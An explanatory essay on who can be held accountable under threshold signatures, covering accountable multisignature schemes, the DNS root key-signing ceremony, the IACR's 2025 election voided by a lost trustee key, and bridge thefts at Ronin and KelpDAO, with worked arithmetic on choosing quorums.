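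The signature is no longer than one person's, but the scheme has other drawbacks. All members must take part in the setup and prove that they know their own secrets, as in FROST's key generation. Signing takes three rounds of messages, and a member may join only one signing at a time. If a listed member drops out, the others must start again with a new list. As with separate signatures, the verifier must know every member's key and decide which lists are sufficient. This allows a rule as specific as "the chief executive or any three senior vice-presidents".

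Accountable schemes also long lacked a way to replace the holders' shares without changing the public key, which Shamir's scheme allows. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) presented the first accountable schemes that can do this.

Micali and colleagues have the signers agree on the list in advance because many multisignatures can help a member avoid responsibility for an action she supports. Suppose members send their signatures to a clerk, who assembles the final set. A member can ask the clerk to use her signature only if there are too few others, which makes the clerk her "guardian angel". If six members of a 3-of-7 group approve something, the published record may name only the three the clerk picked.

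A signature that identifies its signers must also get longer as the group grows, because it has to encode which of the possible quorums signed. Five bits are enough for the 21 quorums of a 5-of-7 group, but a 500-of-1,000 group needs about 995 bits, nearly twice the length of an ordinary Schnorr signature. Size is therefore a serious objection for a network of a thousand machines but not for a committee.

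Bitcoin Optech describes another option for small groups on Bitcoin. The usual signers, A and B, control a payment with a joint key that needs both of them. The pairs A and C, and B and C, have their own joint keys, stored at known positions in a tree of alternatives, so the members can tell from the position which pair signed. A 5-of-7 group would need 21 joint keys, so the method suits only very small groups.

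### Letting only some people find out

Boneh and Komlo's TAPS scheme hides the quorum from the public but not from a chosen investigator. The signers send their parts of an accountable signature to a combiner, which plays the coordinator's role. The combiner publishes the joint commitment, which is random and reveals nothing about who made it, but encrypts the response. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted response completes a valid signature by the required number of members. The proof convinces a verifier of this without revealing the hidden numbers.

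The holder of a secret tracing key can decrypt enough to identify the quorum. In the small example, the tracer would recover the number 34 and try the three pairs of public keys until one satisfied the equation. Boneh and Komlo prove that a corrupt quorum cannot make a valid signature that defeats the tracing. They also prove that it cannot make one that traces to an honest member who never signed that message, even if it has stolen the combiner's key and the tracing key.

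The combiner therefore needs to be trusted only for privacy, since it sees who signs. The tracer is a bigger worry because it can trace any signature. *HiTAPS*, the scheme in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses*, addresses this by requiring witnesses to each tracing. Boneh and Komlo suggest splitting the tracing key among n parties, so that m of them must cooperate to trace a signature.

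The tracing key can also be lost or destroyed. In 2001 Micali and colleagues objected to earlier schemes in which a trusted manager could identify signers, because someone could destroy the manager's computer to escape accountability. The same objection applies to the tracing key. Boneh and Komlo acknowledge that without it their scheme is no different from an anonymous one, so the signers should not be the only people who hold the key.

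Poelstra describes a less demanding compromise that keeps the ordinary signature format. The signers first make an accountable record, for instance by each signing the message separately, and then build a hash of that record into the nonce of their threshold signature. If the original nonce commitment is 66 and the hash is 3, the new commitment is 66 × 8³, which is 8 modulo 103. Any signer can later disclose the 66 and the record, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation and confirm that the signature was tied to the record from the start.

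Each signer can refuse to take part unless the record is included, so one honest signer in the quorum is enough, provided she later discloses the record. If all the signers collude, they can leave the record out or commit to a false one. Poelstra told his audience that no change to the keys or the verification could prevent this while keeping the threshold. After such collusion, members who did not sign cannot prove that they stayed out.

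The table compares these methods for a 5-of-7 group whose keys and numbers take 32 bytes each.

| Method | Size of one signature | Who can identify the signers | Works with software that checks one ordinary signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | 320 bytes | Everyone | No |
| Plain threshold signature | 64 bytes | Nobody, from the signature alone | Yes |
| Accountable-subgroup multisignature | 65 bytes, including the list | Everyone | No |
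| Threshold signature with a committed record | 64 bytes, plus the record kept elsewhere | Anyone to whom a signer shows the record | Yes |
| Private accountability (TAPS) | About 1,000 bytes | The combiner and the tracer | No |

TAPS also has a compressed version for large groups, with signatures about 40 times shorter. Tracing then takes about a million operations for every 40 members, which is still practical.

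### Catching holders who sell their shares

All these schemes try to identify people who sign, but a dishonest holder can sell a share instead of signing. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical collector who offers $100 to each server that holds a share of Alice's data. The collector asks only for the output of a program that strips anything identifying from the share. Bob, who runs one of the servers, realizes that no court could convict him, because Alice dealt the shares and could have produced the same output herself to frame him.

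In this solution, each share has two parts. One contains a secret that only the holder knows, so a dealer cannot fabricate evidence against an innocent holder, even with the help of all the others. The other contains a secret that only the dealer knows and uses to trace a sale. To set this up, the dealer runs a joint computation with each holder, and the holders need registered public keys. The threshold must be at least four, and a share's size grows with the square of the secret's size.

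Tracing a seller also requires both the collector's software and the submitted material. Alice might get these if the collector sells them on or the police seize them. Goyal and colleagues present the scheme as a deterrent and compare it to the tracing systems that broadcasters use against subscribers who leak their decryption keys.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem cut the shares to twice the size of the secret in 2024, but they assume an honest dealer. Baghery and colleagues are sceptical of both designs because the tracer has to query the collector's reconstruction program twice, so a program that destroys itself after one use would defeat the tracing. In their alternative, holders choose the extra secret themselves and publish a commitment to it. Shares are two or three times the size of the secret, and holders can check them. Baghery and colleagues argue that nobody would buy a share stripped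 of its identifying part, because the application it is meant for would reject it. This is less convincing if the secret is a signing key, since the buyer may want to use the key in software that never checks where it came from.

Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) extended the idea from simple thresholds to more complicated rules about which holders may act together. None of these schemes helps if the holders already have ordinary Shamir shares.

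### Keeping a log of who took part

A group that cannot change its signature scheme can log who signed instead, as with Bitcoin Optech's logging server. Signers can delete entries if they run the log themselves, and if the coordinator runs it, they need only persuade the coordinator to help them. Boneh and Komlo give both problems as reasons for not simply having the combiner record each quorum.

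An independent operator would be harder to corrupt, but a colluding quorum can bypass the log. Signers 1 and 2 can produce 66 and 1 without the server by exchanging their four numbers over the telephone, and the verifier will accept the result.

The log is still useful if someone regularly compares it with the signatures in circulation. A signature with no log entry proves that some quorum bypassed the log, or that someone stole enough shares to do so, but it doesn't show who was responsible. The comparison works only if all signatures are visible, as they are on a public blockchain. If a signature is used privately, to unlock a file or start a machine, there may be nothing to compare.

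To close the gap, the group can make the log's operator a compulsory signer, who signs only after recording the other signers. No quorum can then sign without the operator, but the operator can block any signature, and an outage at the log stops all signing. An operator who writes the entries could also invent them, so each approver should sign their own entry with a personal key. The group then maintains an ordinary multisignature alongside its threshold signature. If the verifier can count signatures, checking the multisignature directly is simpler.

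### From the key to the person

Micali and colleagues define their goal as proof that each member of the subgroup "stood behind" the message. The mathematics supports a narrower claim, closer to Boneh and Komlo's wording, in which tracing returns the signers "whose keys must have been used". When the signers are machines, this is the information an investigator needs. In the web-server example, the company traces a rogue server's signatures to find out which of its machines an attacker has broken into.

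A signature identifies the key that was used, but it doesn't prove that the key's owner knowingly and freely approved. An executive may have lent her smart card to an assistant, signed under threat, or approved something that her screen misrepresented. Intruders can also use a key without its owner's knowledge. A signed record of who approved an AI agent's action has the same limit. If an owner claims that someone stole the key, the signature can't show whether the claim is true. Investigators need other evidence, such as who had the device and what it displayed.

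The link between a public key and a name also comes from outside the scheme. Micali and colleagues assume that the verifier already has each signer's authentic key, but do not specify how the verifier gets it. If an administrator can register a new key under an existing member's name, a valid signature will identify the wrong person.

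## The key ceremony for the internet's root zone

At the key ceremonies that protect the domain name system (DNS), witnesses and cameras supply some of the evidence that a signature lacks. The DNS is the directory that turns a name such as example.org into a computer's numerical address.

Engineers designed the DNS without strong security, so someone who can tamper with an answer in transit can send a visitor to the wrong machine. The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add signatures that let software detect false or altered answers. They do not hide the answers or show who is behind a name. The signatures form a chain. The root zone, which lists top-level domains such as .org and .uk, contains a fingerprint of .org's key, and the .org zone contains a fingerprint of example.org's key. Software that checks the chain, usually a *resolver* at an internet provider, must start from a public key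 it already trusts, the root's key-signing key (KSK).

The KSK signs only the list of keys currently valid for the root, and so certifies the zone-signing key held by Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone. Verisign uses that key to sign the zone itself every day and replaces it every quarter. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) creates and keeps the KSK. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, and it works under the older name IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. PTI sets out its rules in the *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025).

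### One ceremony, step by step

PTI normally holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. The first was in Culpeper on 16 June 2010, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. The 62nd was in El Segundo on 12 August 2026. PTI allowed four hours for it and kept the next day in reserve, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026).

The KSK is stored in HSMs behind a series of locked barriers. Slides by Filip, one of the community representatives who take part, describe a ceremony room, a safe room beyond it, one safe for equipment and another for credentials, and a set of small deposit boxes. Different people control each barrier:

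| Role | How many hold it | How many must take part | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator and internal witness | Not fixed | One of each | The safe room, which they enter together |
| Safe controllers | Two for each safe | One for each safe | The two safes |
| Crypto Officers | Seven for each site | Three | The deposit boxes that hold the smartcards |
| Recovery Key Share Holders | Seven | Five | Shares of a key that decrypts the backups |

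The first three rows total seven people, the minimum PTI requires for access to the HSMs. Nobody may hold more than one of these roles.

The administrator works through a script that PTI publishes beforehand. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, the internal witness checks that the administrator follows it and records any deviation. A second administrator and a second witness stay in the ceremony room while the first pair are in the safe room, so nobody is alone there. Filip counted 14 people at the May 2022 ceremony, which lasted six hours and had a script of at least 54 pages.

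Each Crypto Officer brings a metal key to the ceremony. The key opens a deposit box inside PTI's safe, where the officer's smartcard stays in a numbered, tamper-evident bag. The card also needs a PIN, but the PIN adds no security because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a public document, sets it to 11223344 for every card. The security comes from the locked boxes and the number of people needed to reach them.

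Staff start the signing laptop from a non-rewritable disc (Verisign, CircleID, 2023). PTI publishes the disc's contents with a fingerprint, so outsiders can inspect the software and check that they have the same version. PTI also requires an external review of the critical parts of its signing code. Neither the laptop nor the HSM is connected to a network.

Before the ceremony, Verisign sends PTI a request listing the public keys it wants to use in the coming quarter. Staff carry the request to the laptop on removable media. Verisign signs each set of keys in the request with its active key, and the software checks the signatures automatically. Staff also compare a hash of the request with Verisign through a separate channel, such as the telephone, so an intruder who replaced the request on PTI's server would have to tamper with that exchange too.

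Three officers then insert their cards into the HSM, one after another, and must stay while it is active. The HSM holds the whole KSK and enforces the quorum itself. It produces an ordinary RSA signature, which does not identify the officers.

PTI divides the quarter into nine periods of about ten days, and the HSM signs a separate key list for each. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so neighbouring signatures overlap. A stolen KSK signature would soon expire, and Verisign can run the root for a quarter without calling the officers back.

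At the end, staff shut the HSM down and return the equipment to the safes. In ICANN's script for the seventh ceremony, in 2011, all participants signed the internal witness's copy and added their names, citizenship and the time. PTI now publishes the annotated script with footage from three cameras, the logs from the laptop and the HSM, and the software image. Anyone can watch the live broadcast, and a few observers can attend in person. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) calls the ceremony a public event.

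An accounting firm audits the whole arrangement every year. The firm must be independent of PTI, ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's auditor, and its staff may not take part in controlling the key. PTI pays for the audit, and PTI's management decides, with the auditor's advice, how to correct any deficiencies.

### The representatives and what they can refuse

PTI calls the officers and recovery share holders Trusted Community Representatives. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers and seven share holders from 17 countries, with 12 people in reserve. It lists three of the 21 under the United States. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, was an officer from 2010 to 2013.

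IANA's staff choose the trusted community representatives. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, anyone unaffiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign can submit a statement of interest, which staff assess when a place becomes vacant. Successful candidates must pass a background check. The work is unpaid, though IANA offers flights, accommodation and a stipend. IANA may dismiss an officer who cannot attend at least one ceremony a year, and can retire officers after five years. Three current officers have served for more than ten years.

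The recovery share holders seldom travel. PTI keeps encrypted backups of the KSK, and each holder stores a share of the decryption key at a location they choose. Any five of the seven can rebuild that key if the HSMs fail. PTI checks once a year that each holder still has their share.

IANA publishes these volunteers' names and broadcasts their meetings, although *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) calls them "the secret group that keeps the internet secure" and refers to a "covert process". Seven officers at one site cannot reach their cards unless staff open the safe room and the safe, and the seven share holders can rebuild only a key to backups that are locked in PTI's own safes. News stories are therefore misleading when they describe the volunteers, as they often do, as seven people who hold the keys to the internet.

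None of them can change what the root zone contains. The operators of top-level domains ask for changes, PTI checks the requests and Verisign makes the changes. Someone who stole the KSK could certify a false zone-signing key and use it to forge answers, but only for victims whose traffic they could intercept or redirect, because the root servers would still distribute the real zone. The ceremony protects only the KSK, so anyone who misused Verisign's zone-signing key could sign false entries without involving any officer. Verisign has separate controls for that key, and PTI bars people who help control one key from helping to control the other.

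An officer can refuse to open the box, object on camera, or decline to vouch for the ceremony afterwards. Five absent officers could stop a ceremony at one site, but PTI could then use the other site, which has its own seven officers and HSMs. Stopping both would therefore take ten of the 14. Even that would not be a final veto, because IANA's policy calls for emergency procedures in case too few representatives are available, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) has a section on this. After declaring a disaster, PTI may depart from its normal controls with the consent of its own management, provided it documents and announces the changes.

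The officers' power is therefore mainly to delay and to raise the alarm. A walkout by ten respected engineers would become public immediately, and Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures to use while ICANN explained itself. The threat of a walkout may be enough to deter secret misuse of the key, but it would be much weaker against an open decision by ICANN to proceed without the officers.

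### How independent the quorum is

PTI chose its combinations of people so that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million. The officers provide only part of this protection. If each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', the chance that three or more of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270. The rest of the protection comes from the administrator, the internal witness and the two safe controllers, who all work on the PTI and ICANN side. Their employer could instruct all four at once, and the calculation does not account for this.

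PTI also runs both buildings, selects and dismisses the representatives, and writes the rules through a committee of people from PTI and ICANN. The committee invites the public to propose amendments but decides which to adopt, and it can put urgent amendments into force immediately.

Both sites are in the United States, so American authorities could reach all the working copies of the key. The practice statement is subject to California law. It lists private keys among PTI's confidential records, which PTI may disclose if it believes in good faith that a legal process requires it. This may be boilerplate, since PTI adapted the document from an older Verisign text on certificates, but nothing in it commits PTI to resisting a court order. The recovery shares are spread around the world, but the backups they decrypt must stay in the two American buildings while the key is in use. If both sites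 were destroyed, the share holders would have nothing to recover. PTI would have to publish a new key, which it has committed to doing within 48 hours, and resolver operators would have at least 30 days to install it.

The other objection is that attending is a formality. The officers follow a script and sign a request that other people prepared, using cards that share one public PIN, and they have no say in what the root zone should contain. However, they can judge what they are approving better than most people asked to sign something, because the request is short and contains only public keys, and Verisign confirms its hash in a comparison that the officers can follow. They cannot see whether the HSM does anything else while it is active.

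Adding an extra signature unnoticed would also be hard. Someone would have to change the script or the software in front of several people with different employers, and the footage could still reveal the change later. Outsiders can compare the published script with the annotated one and with the logs. These safeguards mostly protect against misuse during a ceremony. A secret session with the same equipment would leave no public record, and only a few victims might see the resulting signature. Preventing that depends on the locks, the alarm records and the people who hold the metal keys.

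### The jammed safe and the pandemic

IANA's list dates the 40th ceremony to Sunday, 16 February 2020. Press reports at the time attributed the delay to a faulty lock that had kept staff out of one of the safes for several days. Having more officers present cannot make up for a safe that will not open, because all the cards for a site are in the same building. The delay did not harm the root because the signatures were for the quarter beginning on 1 April, 45 days later, and PTI's own deadline was 33 days before the quarter began.

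The pandemic was a much harder test, because the officers live on several continents. PTI normally forbids any KSK signature that expires more than 180 days ahead. On 7 April 2020 the policy committee changed the rules to allow extra signatures. On 23 April the 41st ceremony produced signatures for three quarters, up to the end of March 2021. The 42nd, in February 2021, covered the rest of that year. Together they produced signatures that would normally have required six ceremonies, and the root had valid signatures throughout.

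Under the amended rules, PTI holds the extra signatures in safe storage and passes them to Verisign only when they come within the 180-day limit. The current practice statement requires PTI and Verisign to agree to the release and executives at both to approve it, but it does not require the officers to take part. By signing nine months' worth of key lists in one afternoon, the officers gave up the chance to withhold their cooperation each quarter. This was a reasonable way to keep DNSSEC running, but the operator alone decided to change who controlled the key's use.

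Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, write that remote attendance had to replace in-person ceremonies, which resumed in 2022. They date the disruption to 2021, but the list shows that it had begun by April 2020. Officers attending by video could not turn their metal keys in California, so either somebody else opened the box with the officer's key or staff forced it open. The officers could still object to what they saw, but they no longer had physical control over their cards.

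### Changing the key in 2018 and 2026

PTI can create a new KSK in an afternoon, but getting every resolver to trust it takes years because each one keeps its own copy of the public key. ICANN first publishes the new key in the root zone, signed by the old one. A resolver that follows the standard automatic procedure adds the new key to its trusted list after observing it there for 30 days. ICANN then switches to signing with the new key, and any resolver that still trusts only the old one stops resolving names. The switch comes ten days into a quarter, at the start of the second signing period, which is why both changes so far have fallen on 11 October.

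ICANN planned the first change of the key for 11 October 2017. Shortly before that date, a new reporting feature suggested that some resolvers had only the old key. Wessels and Arends describe the signals as "noisy" because some reports were contradictory and others named keys that had never been in use. ICANN postponed the change by a year. In a 2017 article on CircleID, Verisign supported the decision and saw no urgent cryptographic or security need to replace the key.

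The postponement also shows that a ceremony does not determine whether the key changes. PTI held a ceremony on 17 August and did not hold another until 18 October, a week after the planned switch, so the signatures that kept the old key in service must have existed since August. The officers had made both outcomes possible, and ICANN and Verisign chose between them. The same was true in August 2026, when PTI published four signing logs: one for going ahead with the second change, one for making no change and two for backing out.

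ICANN used the extra year to analyse the reports, contact software developers and reach operators whose resolvers were not ready. It made the switch on 11 October 2018. Four days later, it reported minimal disruption and no significant number of users with lasting problems in *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018). In the slides *Root Zone KSK Rollover update*, Arends mentions fewer than ten reports of trouble on social media, mailing lists and forums, and lists two outages that the change may have caused, at the Irish provider eir and at Consolidated Communications in Vermont. PTI deleted the old private key from its HSMs in 2019.

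ICANN had planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted that schedule. PTI generated a replacement in April 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the HSMs that held it. After moving to another vendor's devices, PTI generated the current key, KSK-2024, in April 2024. The 2018 key stayed in service for eight years, although PTI's practice statement schedules a change as required or after five years of operation.

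ICANN first published KSK-2024 in the root zone in January 2025. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trusted keys had it, according to Wessels and Arends, and adoption had followed nearly the same curve as in the previous key change. These resolvers are a sample, so the figure does not show how many others were unprepared. About 3.5% still listed the key from 2010, which ICANN had revoked seven years earlier. This suggests that neglected settings can remain in place for years.

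The second change went ahead on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later ICANN announced that it had completed the switch as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN had also received reports that the change had affected some systems, and was still assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, after which ICANN and Verisign can no longer go back to it.

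## Choosing the quorum: the lost key in the 2025 IACR election

The root zone's operator can hold a ceremony with only three of the site's seven officers. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the non-profit that runs the main academic conferences on cryptography, had no such margin in its 2025 leadership election. Three people held keys to the encrypted votes, and the votes could not be counted because all three keys were needed and one holder had lost his.

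### A vote that nobody could count

The IACR's members were electing three directors and four officers. Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Members used Helios, an open-source system that encrypts each ballot in the voter's browser. The three members of the election committee, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung (IACR, 2025), served as trustees, and each kept a private key.

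*REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on the role of such trustees, describes how Helios makes its key. The method is FROST's key generation without the sharing step, so nobody holds a share of anyone else's secret. With the numbers from the FROST example, trustees with secrets 2, 9 and 11 publish 64, 76 and 23. The product of the published values, 14, is the public key that encrypts the ballots.

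To vote, a member encodes yes as 1 or no as 0, picks a random number r, and publishes two numbers: 8ʳ, and 14ʳ multiplied by 8 for a yes or by 1 for a no. Suppose three members vote yes, no and yes, with the random numbers 2, 4 and 7. Multiplying their first published numbers gives 8¹³, or 30, and multiplying their second gives 14¹³ × 8², or 13. The pair 30 and 13 encrypts the total, so the trustees can count the votes without decrypting any individual ballot.

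Working modulo 103, each trustee raises 30 to the power of their own secret, which gives 76, 66 and 72. These multiply to 34, and dividing 13 by 34 gives 64, or 8², so the total is two votes. If the third trustee has lost the secret 11, the other two can still supply 76 and 66, but the missing number could be any of the 17 powers of 8. Each possibility gives a different total, from 0 to 16, so the two remaining trustees learn nothing about the result.

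After voting closed, the IACR's public election page showed that two trustees had uploaded their part of the decryption and that Yung had not. In a statement that Turner quotes, the IACR said he had "irretrievably lost" his key through an honest mistake, and that it could neither obtain nor verify the outcome. It voided the election on 21 November and began a new one the same day, with the same candidates and electoral roll, to run until 20 December. From then on, two of the three trustees would be enough to decrypt the result. The IACR also promised clearer written procedures for trustees, and Michel Abdalla, its president, replaced Yung, who had resigned as a trustee. The rerun evidently produced a result, since the IACR lists Allison Bishop as president for 2026 to 2028.

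Gutmann (2025) forwarded the announcement to a cryptography mailing list with the title *When your security is too secure* as his only comment. But the old rule was meant to keep individual ballots secret. The three secrets that decrypt the total can also decrypt any single ballot, and the IACR did not want any two trustees to be able to do that. The accuracy of the count did not depend on the rule, because outsiders can check a Helios tally without any secret.

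The new rule gives up part of that protection. A reader commenting on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) asked whether any two trustees could now collude, and they can. Another reader proposed 3-of-5, which still stops two colluders and tolerates two lost keys, but requires two more trustees.

The old rule also let the last trustee to act see the result before deciding whether to block it. Once 76 and 66 are public, the third trustee can compute 72 in private and read the result. The IACR called its own loss a mistake, but under the same rule a dishonest trustee who disliked a result could claim to have lost a key. Under 2-of-3, the other two trustees could still finish the count.

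The three trustees may also not have been fully independent of one another. The IACR (2025) lists all three, along with Abdalla, as members of the same board in its minutes for October 2025. Abdalla's term as president was ending with this election. Board colleagues may be honest, but they meet often and share an interest in the organisation, so a rule against collusion between two of them has more to guard against than it would among strangers. Benaloh and colleagues add that many election trustees simply press the buttons they are told to press, and that trustees typically all use identical software, which could leak every secret while showing each trustee what they expect to see.

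### Why the IACR did not already have a lower threshold

Many people found the incident comic because Shamir had solved the problem of missing key holders in 1979. But Helios did not support m-of-n decryption, according to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever with a specialist in voting systems. The hosts were partly working from memory, but Benaloh and colleagues also describe the Helios method as needing every key.

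Benaloh and colleagues give a simple way round this. Three trustees sit at a table, and each gives a copy of their secret to the person on their left. Everyone then holds two of the three secrets, so any two people together hold all three, which gives a 2-of-3 quorum without new mathematics.

Larger groups need the kind of distributed key generation that FROST uses. This threshold method requires private channels between trustees, several rounds of messages, and code that even an expert may hesitate to review on the spot. The all-trustees method takes about a dozen lines of Python, so a knowledgeable trustee can read the code during the ceremony.

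Threshold key generation is also easier to get wrong, especially if the threshold is high. If at least m trustees are honest, their checks on the shares they receive together determine what each dealer has shared. In a 3-of-3 group with two cheats, the only honest trustee checks a single point on a parabola, which is not enough to determine the curve. Benaloh and colleagues show that one cheat can then cancel the others' commitments, as in FROST without its proofs, and invent the remaining commitments so that the honest trustee's check succeeds. That cheat ends up knowing the whole key. They found this flaw in a published election protocol that was claimed to be safe for any threshold. Belenios, a voting system whose designers cite that protocol, avoids the flaw because it also makes each trustee prove knowledge of their final share.

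### Theft against lockout

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their key to an attacker and, separately, a 5% chance of being unavailable.

If each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and each holder a 5% chance of being unavailable, an attacker facing a 3-of-3 quorum gets all three keys with probability 0.05³ = 0.0125%. The group also needs all three holders, so it is locked out with probability 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. Under 2-of-3, an attacker needs at least two keys. The probability of stealing exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%, and adding the case of all three gives 0.725%. The group is locked out if at least two holders are unavailable, which also has a probability of 0.725%.

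| Rule | Attacker obtains a quorum | Group is stuck | Attacker obtains a quorum, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 1.0% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 1.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 1.0% |

On these numbers, 3-of-5 has a lower risk of both lockout and theft than 2-of-3. Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 prevents lockout when exactly one holder is missing (13.5%) but allows theft when an attacker has exactly two keys (0.71%). The first probability is 19 times the second, so 3-of-3 is better than 2-of-3 only if a theft would do more than 19 times as much harm as a lockout. For 3-of-3 to be better than 3-of-5, a theft would have to do more than about 137 times as much harm.

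A lockout meant a month's delay, some embarrassment and a second round of voting for the IACR, whereas exposed ballots could not be made secret again, so a cautious association could have defended a high threshold. The IACR's mistake was more that it let each key be so easy to lose. Suppose each trustee had kept a backup that cut the chance of losing a key from 5% to 1% but raised the chance of theft to 8%. Under 3-of-3, the group would be locked out 3% of the time, and an attacker would obtain all three keys only 0.05% of the time. Benaloh and colleagues make the general point that a backup of one key is less dangerous when an attacker also needs the others.

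The last column adds a 1% chance of a common-cause failure that exposes every holder. Attackers breached THORChain, Liquid and Chainflip, all threshold systems, in 2026. With the common cause included, going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts the risk of theft by only about a third, rather than by a factor of six, and going on to 5-of-9 gains almost nothing more. Halving the chance of a common-cause failure, for example by having some holders use different software, would lower the 3-of-5 group's risk from 1.1% to 0.6%.

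A single cause can also lock out a group of key holders, as happened during the pandemic and when a jammed safe delayed the 40th root ceremony.

### Ronin: five of nine keys within one company's reach

Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. A bridge links Ronin to the Ethereum blockchain and pays out there when enough of Ronin's validators, the machines that confirm transactions, have signed. In 2022 the bridge needed signatures from five of the nine validators, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*.

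Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. An attacker got into its systems by phishing an employee, according to the news site ForkLog, and so had four of the five signatures needed. The fifth came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had asked Axie DAO for help with a surge of users, and Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The attacker used it through a server that Sky Mavis ran for fee-free transactions.

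Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that the attacker took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a digital dollar) on 23 March 2022. ForkLog put the total at $625 million.

If nine separate holders each had a 5% chance of having their key compromised, an attacker would obtain five keys about once in 30,000 tries. A break-in at Sky Mavis exposed four keys together. If that break-in had a 5% chance of succeeding and the attacker also needed a key from any one of the other five validators, the overall chance was 5% × 22.6%, or 1.1%. The forgotten permission supplied the fifth signature automatically, which raised the chance to 5% and meant that one company in effect controlled the bridge, despite its 5-of-9 rule.

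Withdrawing the permission would therefore have helped, but spreading the four keys among four organisations would have helped far more. An audit that only counted keys would have missed both problems. To find them, an auditor would have had to check who else could make each holder's key sign.

Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine, Fortune (2022) reported. With the permission withdrawn, a thief who broke into Sky Mavis would also need four of the other five validators, a chance of about one in 670,000. But any two missing validators now stop the bridge, which happens 7% of the time if each is missing 5% of the time. An outage at Sky Mavis alone would also stop it. A month later the company announced that it would expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100 (The Block, *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'*, 2022). The extra validators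 add security only to the extent that different organisations run them. Small sets of signers remain a weak point. In 2026 the bridge of AFX Trade lost $24.15 million after attackers compromised five validators' signatures, according to the Russian security magazine Xakep.

### KelpDAO: a threshold of one

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH that users can move between blockchains. On 18 April 2026 attackers took about $290 million from its bridge. What follows relies mainly on Xakep's account, which gives few technical details.

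The bridge used LayerZero, a system that carries messages between blockchains. Before a message takes effect, one or more independent networks, called verifiers, confirm that somebody really sent it. Each application chooses how many verifiers must confirm its messages, and KelpDAO required only one.

The attackers tricked a LayerZero developer and obtained his session keys, the temporary credentials for systems he was logged in to. They used these keys to take over some of the servers that report what is happening on a blockchain, then flooded the outside servers with traffic until they stopped responding. The compromised servers confirmed a forged message, and the bridge released unbacked rsETH. The attackers pledged these tokens as collateral at Aave, a lending service, and borrowed real assets. The value customers kept in Aave fell by $6.28 billion within 48 hours, and nine services suspended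 their markets.

The arithmetic above assumes that theft and unavailability are independent, but here the attackers used unavailability to carry out a theft. Suppose a program consults five servers and an attacker controls two. If the program requires three matching answers out of five, silencing the three honest servers only makes it stop. If it accepts a majority of the servers that reply, silencing those three leaves the attacker with two votes out of two. A quorum should therefore be a fixed number or a fraction of all holders. The same caution applies to committees whose rules let the members present decide.

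LayerZero lets an application require several verifiers, but about 47% of the applications built on it, more than 1,200, use only one, according to Dune analytics data cited by Xakep. The default setting and the extra cost probably explain some of this. A second verifier also adds little security if it reads from the same servers as the first.

### Models of the best threshold

The 5% figures assume that every key carries the same risk and that theft and loss are independent. Ittay Eyal's 2021 analysis of cryptocurrency wallets instead gives each key four possible states: safe, lost, leaked (both the owner and an attacker have it) and stolen (only the attacker has it). A stolen key counts as both a loss and a theft. Suppose the chances of the four states are 92%, 3%, 3% and 2%. The owner then lacks each key 5% of the time and the attacker has it 5% of the time, as before. A 2-of-3 wallet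 fails through loss or theft 1.32% of the time, against 1.44% if the two were independent, so assuming independence is close enough for most purposes.

Eyal's approach also allows keys of unequal quality and rules other than "any m", such as "this key and either of those two". The number of possible rules grows so fast that a computer cannot try them all for more than a handful of keys.

*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, a 2025 analysis, takes a different route and looks for a formula. It writes the threshold as a fraction τ, so 2-of-3 is 0.67. The owner can meet the threshold with probability p and an attacker with probability q, and both fall as τ rises:

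- p = 1 − (a/2)τ²
- q = 1 − (b/2)τ²

The owner's chance of meeting the threshold falls quickly as the threshold rises if a is large, and the attacker's falls quickly if b is large. The owner loses everything if they cannot meet the threshold, whether the attacker takes the money or it stays locked. If the owner and the attacker can both meet it, they race for the money and the owner loses half the time. The expected loss, as a fraction of the funds, is therefore 1 − p + pq/2.

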